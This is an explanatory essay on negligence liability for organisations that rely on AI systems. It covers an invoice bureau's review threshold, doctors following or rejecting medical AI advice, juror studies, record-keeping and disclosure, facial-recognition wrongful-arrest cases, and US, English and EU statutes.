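Suppose that, for five cents an invoice, software could compare each invoice with the supplier's earlier ones and catch 10% of the system's errors, mainly duplicates. On a $900 invoice, it would prevent an expected loss of 45 cents, nine times its cost. The bureau could be careless for not running the comparison even if it was right to skip human review. An organisation that uses the break-even rule to drop a review should therefore also look for cheaper precautions.

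Another difference is how much arithmetic a court will do. American judges usually tell jurors to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done, and many jurors never see the formula. They may find it hard to accept that a $4 review wasn't worthwhile when they know it would have saved this client $900. The bureau would have to persuade them to consider all 8,000 routine invoices, as the bureau did when it set the threshold.

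Statutes can also override the comparison, as Arizona's law on insurance denials does. In many states, breaking a safety law that protects people like the claimant can be enough to establish carelessness, or can count as evidence of it.

If the bureau took reasonable care, negligence law leaves the cost of wrong payments with its clients. The clients could still negotiate a contract under which the bureau bears that cost.

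### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. In *Moffatt*, the Canadian tribunal had rejected a similar argument, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Under AB 316, a defendant can no longer treat an AI system's decision as a separate cause of the harm. The claimant still has to prove each part of the claim, and the defendant can still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A Californian bureau couldn't defend itself by saying "the system decided to pay", but it could say that it had tested the system on 1,000 invoices and found five errors. The law therefore makes the decision to rely on the system more important.

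### Should clinicians follow a more accurate system?

Doctors could face a claim whether they follow an AI system's advice or reject it. Legal scholars disagree about how the law should treat each choice.

The main argument for treating a doctor who follows a well-tested system as careful is that imposing liability could harm patients. If the system makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, holding doctors liable whenever they follow its rare bad advice would encourage them to overrule it too often. Clyde & Co expect defendants to argue that reasonable reliance on a wrong output is not a breach of duty. If that argument succeeded, the patient would have to consider a claim against the developer. In England such a claim might be difficult, because strict liability for defective products probably doesn't cover software on its own.

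The argument against legally protecting doctors who follow AI advice is that they may have information about the patient that the system lacks, and protection would give them less reason to look for it. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians made worse treatment decisions when they saw mostly wrong predictions than when they worked without AI. A rule that automatically treated those decisions as careful would excuse the deference that made them worse.

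In *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) expect negligence law to push hospitals towards machine diagnosis once it is clearly better than diagnosis by doctors. They warn that doctors could then lose the skill to notice its mistakes, and they propose changing the law to preserve meaningful participation by doctors. This might protect patients in future, but it could also require hospitals to pay for human involvement that adds little to the accuracy of today's diagnoses.

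It is also disputed whether rejecting better advice from an AI system is a breach. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the law then encouraged doctors to use AI mainly to confirm their existing plans, because following standard care protected them even when the system correctly recommended something else. The Taskforce's radiologist example suggests a different standard as good systems become common. Under *Bolam*, however, a doctor who rejects the advice still has a defence if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same for a logical reason.

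Jurors may not give doctors the protection that Price and colleagues described. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. Participants judged doctors who accepted AI advice to give standard care more favorably than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended non-standard care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care received no similar protection. The participants read short scenarios, without the expert evidence and deliberation of a trial.

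A system's higher overall accuracy doesn't prove that a doctor was careless to overrule it. Suppose a doctor and a system each check the same 1,000 scans for cancer. They agree on 850 scans and are right about 800 of them. On the other 150, the system is right 100 times and the doctor 50 times. The system's accuracy is 90% and the doctor's is 85%, but the doctor is right in a third of their disagreements.

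A doctor who overruled the system without a reason would be hard to defend on these figures, but a doctor who had noticed a scar from earlier surgery might have been right to overrule it. A court should therefore ask why the doctor disagreed. The hospital could also send the 150 disputed scans to a second doctor, which would take far less work than reviewing all 1,000 again. This would miss the 50 scans on which the first doctor and the system were both wrong.

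## How the written record helps or harms a defence

If the client sues over the $900 duplicate, the trial may come two years after the payment. By then the payments manager may have left and the vendor will probably have replaced the model. Witnesses will struggle to say what the bureau knew when it stopped reviewing routine invoices, so both sides will turn to the reliance record.

### What a record can prove

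With a dated record, the bureau can prove that someone considered the risk before the loss. The finance director and the head of risk signed an entry giving the expected number of wrong payments as 40 a month. An expert can use the entry on reasons to redo the arithmetic and judge whether a careful bureau would have accepted that number. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell expect disputes to depend on this kind of evidence: why a professional chose a tool, whether it suited the task, how its outputs were checked and what the client knew.

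Test results can also settle arguments that would otherwise depend on memory. In a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest at a casino in Reno, Nevada, the casino's security director said about 10% of the alerts from its facial-recognition system were false, while a former security officer put the figure closer to 50%, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

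Evidence that a manager ordered checks doesn't prove that staff carried them out. In *Ward v Tesco Stores* (1976), an English case, a customer slipped on spilt yoghurt. Tesco's staff brushed the floor five or six times a day and had instructions for dealing with spills, but the company had no evidence of when anyone had last brushed it before the fall, and the customer won. The bureau would have a similar problem if its record required a monthly sample of 200 payments but it had no results for the month before the loss.

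### Reasons written at the time

If the bureau had no record and the payments manager worked out the break-even rule in the week after the claim arrived, she might reach the same $1,143 limit. But she would already know which payment had gone wrong and would have a motive to choose figures that justified it.

Her analysis could still help, because a bureau that arrived at a sensible limit by luck may have met the standard of care. The bureau will find that harder to prove, partly because of hindsight. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, warns that courts may reason backwards from an accident to a missing precaution, especially when nobody can reconstruct how an AI system failed. A forecast made before the loss is a good answer to that reasoning, because its author didn't know the outcome.

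A reason recorded early can also harm the defence if it is a bad one. If the entry read "limit set to match the two reviewers available", the client could use it to show that the bureau had never considered the risk.

### Following professional guidance

A record can show which guidance the bureau followed and how it applied that guidance to invoices. This is useful evidence, but not a guaranteed defence. Guidance covers typical cases, and a defendant may know something about its own case that the guidance doesn't address.

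An English judge dealt with this problem in *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), brought by the widow of a factory worker who had died of cancer after years of contact with oil. The judge said that an employer may normally follow recognised practice unless it is clearly bad, but may have to do more than other employers if it knows more about a risk than most of them do. An industry guideline that approved sampling would therefore be a weak defence if the bureau's own samples had revealed missed duplicates.

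### When staff break the organisation's own rule

American courts often let jurors hear that a defendant broke its own rule, but the rule doesn't become the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer who slipped on a puddle relied on the store's manual. The trial judge told jurors they could treat the manual as evidence of what Wal-Mart recognised as ordinary care. Indiana's supreme court ordered a new trial because a company may choose to be more careful than the law requires. If every such rule became a legal minimum, companies would have a reason to write fewer of them.

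English judges also treat it as evidence when a defendant breaks its own rule. They ask why the defendant thought the rule necessary, then decide for themselves what reasonable care required. If the bureau's contract includes the rule, the client can also sue for breach of contract.

Claimants in recent lawsuits over facial recognition have used police departments' own rules to support their cases. Many US departments tell officers that a match is only a lead and that they need other evidence before an arrest. The lawsuits mostly allege breaches of the US Constitution rather than negligence, so the main question is whether the officer had probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the person had committed a crime. Breaking a department's rule doesn't in itself breach the Constitution, but the rule can be evidence of what the officer knew.

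In August 2024 a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran the man's image through facial-recognition software, which returned a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, and Kilmer concluded that Osorio was the man at the bank. Osorio spent about two weeks in jail. Prosecutors later dropped the charges because he had been at work in Nebraska at the time. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that the department's policy treated a match as guidance that could not establish probable cause without further investigation.

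In 2026, Judge Chad Meredith refused to rule for Kilmer before the parties had gathered evidence. He reasoned that the policy had put the detective on notice that he couldn't rely on AI alone. He also compared unquestioning trust in the software to trust in a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. The judge had to assume at this stage that Osorio's allegations were true, and Kilmer may still win.

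Porcha Woodruff lost a similar case in August 2025. Detroit police arrested her for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, after a facial-recognition search led them to put her photograph in a lineup and the victim picked it out. The judge found the arrest troubling but held that Woodruff's lawyer hadn't shown a lack of probable cause (White, *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*). Detroit now forbids arrests based solely on a facial-recognition match, or on a lineup that came from one. If an officer made the same arrest today, the claimant could cite that rule as Osorio cited Florence's.

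An organisation with no rule can still be compared with others that have one. Fargo, North Dakota, had no rule when its police sought the arrest of Angela Lipps after a false facial recognition match. Lipps lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee and spent six months in jail over thefts she had not committed. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that her lawyers cite the rules of North Dakota and the neighbouring city of West Fargo, which prohibit relying exclusively on a match. Fargo admits that it had no formal policy and gave no in-house training, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. It denies breaking the law and says its investigators used other methods too. No court has yet decided who is right.

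### Whether an accepted error rate looks careful or callous

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to passengers who were severely burned when a Chevrolet Malibu's fuel tank caught fire. An internal GM memo had put the value of preventing deaths in such fires at no more than $2.40 a vehicle, and the plaintiffs said that moving the tank would have cost $8.59. The trial judge cut the award to about $1.1 billion.

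Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, calculates that GM should have valued the benefit of moving the tank at about $77 a vehicle, so its own method, applied correctly, would have favoured the move. The jurors had a more basic objection, with one complaining that people seemed to be just numbers to the company.

Viscusi tested this reaction in two experiments with almost 700 US adults eligible for jury service. Each read about a carmaker that had declined to change a faulty electrical design. The change would have cost $40 million, or $4 million for each of the ten deaths it was expected to prevent. Participants then decided whether to award punitive damages, and how much.

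| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued each life at $800,000, the compensation courts had awarded | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued each life at $3 million, the safety regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Ignored an analysis by a staff engineer | 89% | $3 million |
| Explained that similar analyses had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

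The company that used the regulator's figure received the largest penalty. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated $3 million as a starting point that their award had to exceed. Even with the best explanation, the median award fell only to the level for a company that had done no analysis.

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun accepted the results but questioned Viscusi's view that hindsight explained them. All the participants knew about the deaths, so the experiment couldn't show whether that knowledge had changed their estimate of the risk. They may have thought it wrong to trade lives for money. If so, a clearer explanation of the probabilities would not have changed many minds.

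The participants judged short scenarios alone, without a trial or a jury's discussion. The danger is also smaller for the bureau than for a carmaker, because its errors cause financial losses rather than deaths. Ordinary carelessness is usually not enough for punitive damages in the US, and English courts seldom award them. Judges decide almost all English negligence claims without a jury. A US hospital has more reason to worry, and its record should explain what other safety measures it chose and how patients benefit, not just how much it saves.

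An organisation that writes nothing down avoids recording an embarrassing number, but it also loses the analysis. Viscusi argues that verdicts like the one against GM led carmakers to stop studying these trade-offs. GM's 315-page report on the faulty ignition switches it recalled in 2014, which caused at least 13 deaths, mentioned no safety studies, and the company had told staff to avoid the word "defect". Viscusi's explanation for the missing studies is an inference, but their absence did not spare GM the maximum fine for failing to report the defect.

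### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Experiments on medical AI suggest that an error rate can also help a defendant. In a 2025 study, more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In one version, the radiologist missed bleeding in the brain, and just over 56% of people sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI. That share was 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the system had found it.

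Some participants also learned the system's false omission rate, the share of its "all clear" results that are wrong. When both the radiologist and the system had missed the bleed, this information reduced the share of participants who sided with the patient from a half to a third. Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that without it, people may assume AI is always right.

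The results probably differ from Viscusi's because jurors took the false omission rate as a reminder that the machine makes mistakes, and nobody in the scenario had accepted those mistakes to save money. A reliance record contains both error rates and cost savings, so jurors might be more sympathetic to a bureau's test results than to the $4 it saved on each review.

The order in which a radiologist and an AI system read a scan can also affect how people judge liability. In a 2026 study by some of the same researchers, 282 people judged a radiologist who missed a bleed that an AI system had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI system flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand (Penn State, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). A hospital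 with a time-stamped log could prove that its radiologist had formed an independent view. But a second reading takes time, and nobody knows whether it would help when the AI system misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated Tobia and colleagues' experiment on how people judge doctors who accept or reject AI advice. They also tested German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. When the AI system recommended standard care, 1,202 US adults rated the doctor's decision 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness if the doctor accepted the advice and 4.74 if the doctor rejected it. The 248 German doctors gave ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. When the system recommended non-standard care, both groups gave similar ratings to accepting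 and rejecting the advice.

The data are from 2023 and 2024, and opinions of AI may have changed since then. A doctor made the decision in every scenario, so none of these studies tested how jurors would treat an organisation that had decided human review was unnecessary.

### Disclosure and legal privilege

The bureau can't disclose only the helpful parts of its file. In England, parties generally have to disclose documents that damage their own case as well as those they rely on. In US federal courts, each side can demand relevant material if the request is proportionate to the case. That could include old versions of the record, failed tests and a supervisor's text messages. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell point to a 2025 ruling in which an English tribunal declined to treat AI-assisted document review as necessarily experimental, so a damaging message may be found even among thousands of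 others.

An instruction not to record something can become evidence. In the Reno case, court records show that superiors ordered a detective not to write up her conclusion that a fellow officer's arrest was wrongful. Leaving out unhelpful facts is also risky. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that when police applied for a warrant after a facial-recognition match, they did not mention that the image was poor or that a search of licence-plate records suggested the suspect's cars had been elsewhere. If the bureau left a failed test out of its record, the client could make a similar accusation.

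Legal privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential exchanges with its lawyer about legal advice. A related protection covers documents prepared mainly for a current or expected lawsuit. A reliance record will rarely qualify, because its purpose is to tell clerks which invoices they may pay. Copying a lawyer into the email doesn't change that purpose. Even where privilege applies, it protects the advice rather than the underlying facts. If the bureau cites its lawyer's approval as proof of care, it may also have to disclose the advice.

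The bureau should write the reliance record assuming that a claimant will read it, and ask its lawyers about liability in separate correspondence.

A manager may also worry that lowering the limit after a loss will look like an admission of fault. US federal courts don't allow such a change as proof of negligence, though a party may use it for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible. An English judge can hear about the change but must judge the bureau by what it knew, or should have known, at the time of the payment.

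### Destroying records

An organisation may delete old records under a routine schedule, but it has to stop once it reasonably expects a claim. The bureau would then have to turn off automatic deletion of emails, payment logs and monthly samples, and ask the vendor to keep its own logs. Before any claim appears, the deadlines for suing can guide how long the bureau keeps records. In England a client generally has six years to sue for breach of contract or negligence. Data protection law may require the bureau to delete some personal details sooner.

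If a party loses electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, a US federal court can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. The court must find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence before it can tell jurors to presume that the evidence was unfavourable. English judges can draw conclusions against a party that destroys documents, and may strike out its case if a fair trial is no longer possible.

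A gap in the record can harm a defence even if nobody deleted anything. According to A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks English courts could draw inferences about causation where a defendant's failure to record or keep information contributed to the uncertainty. If a bureau never logged which model version recommended a payment, a judge might resolve a doubt about that model in the client's favour.

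### Whether naming a reviewer shifts blame to staff

A reviewer whose name is on every approval is easy to blame. Htin uses the term "liability sponge" for someone who absorbs the consequences of a system's failure. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. Htin attributes the driver's inattention partly to the job of passively watching a system that usually works.

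Richard Jager, the arresting officer in the Reno case, took full responsibility when the claimant's lawyers questioned him under oath. But Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that he had called his sergeant during the incident, and that the sergeant had told him to make the arrest so that fingerprints could establish the man's identity. The claimant's lawyers argue that the city is liable because it failed to train its officers.

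In an ordinary negligence claim, naming a reviewer doesn't release the employer from vicarious liability. Htin would go further and hold an organisation negligent if it puts a person in the loop without designing a review that the person can do. For example, the reviewer might have to enter a judgement before seeing the AI system's answer and practise on cases where the system fails.

The record can protect the reviewer. If a bureau reviewer misses a forged invoice, the logs may show that her workload had just risen from 500 risky invoices a month to 667, and that managers knew reviewers were missing planted errors. That evidence suggests the managers were at fault, but it exists only if the bureau records working conditions as well as names. It also won't always spare the employee, since a claimant can sue both. Lipps, for example, is seeking punitive damages from the Fargo detective personally.

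### Statutes that reward documented risk management

Viscusi proposed a law to protect companies that analyse risks properly. Under it, a carmaker that used the government's method and value of life could show its analysis to the jury, but the claimant couldn't introduce it separately. Existing AI statutes give companies much less protection.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans certain harmful uses of AI, such as building a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A defendant can avoid liability if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Htin describes this as a safe harbour from liability for developers. But the defence applies to enforcement of the Act, which only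 the state's attorney general can carry out. It wouldn't stop a Texan client from suing the bureau for negligence.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, would have presumed that an organisation used reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination if it met the Act's requirements, including a risk management programme. It left enforcement to the attorney general and gave private parties no right to sue under it. Lawmakers later postponed its start to 30 June 2026, so an organisation should check what is now in force before relying on it.

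A legislature can create a defence to private claims. A 2018 Ohio law gives businesses a defence to certain tort claims over data breaches, including negligence claims, if they keep to a written cybersecurity programme based on a recognised framework. The Texas Act has no equivalent for careless reliance on AI. A bureau there could still offer its compliance with the NIST framework as ordinary evidence of care, and the court would decide how much weight to give it.

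### The EU Product Liability Directive

From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply new product liability rules that treat software, including AI systems, as a product. The rules cover products that go on the market or into service after that date. An individual can claim for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data without proving carelessness. The rules exclude property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes.

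A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Htin's summary leaves out the likelihood condition. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

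Governments have to write these rules into national law. The rules apply mainly to manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain. They don't generally apply to an organisation that only uses an AI system, unless it substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control and then makes it available to others. The invoice bureau would also be outside the rules because its clients are companies and because their losses are purely financial.

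A hospital patient could use the rules against the maker of a faulty diagnostic system, but a claim that the hospital relied on the system carelessly would still depend on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help claimants prove fault in cases involving AI, including claims against some users of high-risk systems, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Three files from the invoice bureau

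Suppose the bureau never set a threshold. Clerks gradually stopped reviewing invoices because the system was usually right, and the bureau made a wrong payment of $1,800. The missing document doesn't make the bureau negligent, but nobody can say who decided that review was unnecessary, or on what evidence. The client's expert retests 500 old invoices and estimates an error rate of 2%. At that rate, a $4 review that catches 70% of errors would have prevented an expected loss of $25.20. The bureau may believe the true rate was much lower, but it has no earlier test to support this.

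Suppose the bureau had the $1,143 cap, but a supervisor lifted it at month end for familiar suppliers without recording the exception, and a wrong payment of $4,000 went out. The client can compare the payment log with the record to show that a required review never took place. It can also use the bureau's own figures, an error rate of 0.5% and a catch rate of 70%, to show that a $4 review would have prevented an expected loss of $14. At that catch rate, a reviewer would probably have stopped the payment, which also helps the client prove causation.

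The bureau could reply that its cap was stricter than the law required. This would be a reasonable argument for a $1,200 invoice, where review would have prevented an expected loss of only $4.20, but it is a poor one for a $4,000 invoice. Recording the exception would not have made it sensible, but the approvers would have had to give a reason and might have chosen to pay the invoices a day late instead.

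In the last case, the bureau kept to its rules and 40 of its 8,000 routine payments were wrong, exactly the number it had predicted in its record. The errors cost clients $16,000. A client who lost $400 can prove that the bureau expected such errors, but expecting them does not in itself make the bureau careless. Reviewing that client's invoice would have cost $4 and prevented an expected loss of $1.40. The bureau can also produce its two tests of 1,000 invoices and its monthly samples, which makes this the easiest of the three cases to defend.

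The client could still win by showing that many of the 40 were duplicates, which a five-cent software check might have caught, or that its contract promised a review. The total number of errors also matters less than how they were spread among clients. If 30 of the 40 were among one client's 300 routine invoices, that client's error rate was 10%, and the bureau could not answer its claim by citing a forecast of 0.5% for the whole bureau.
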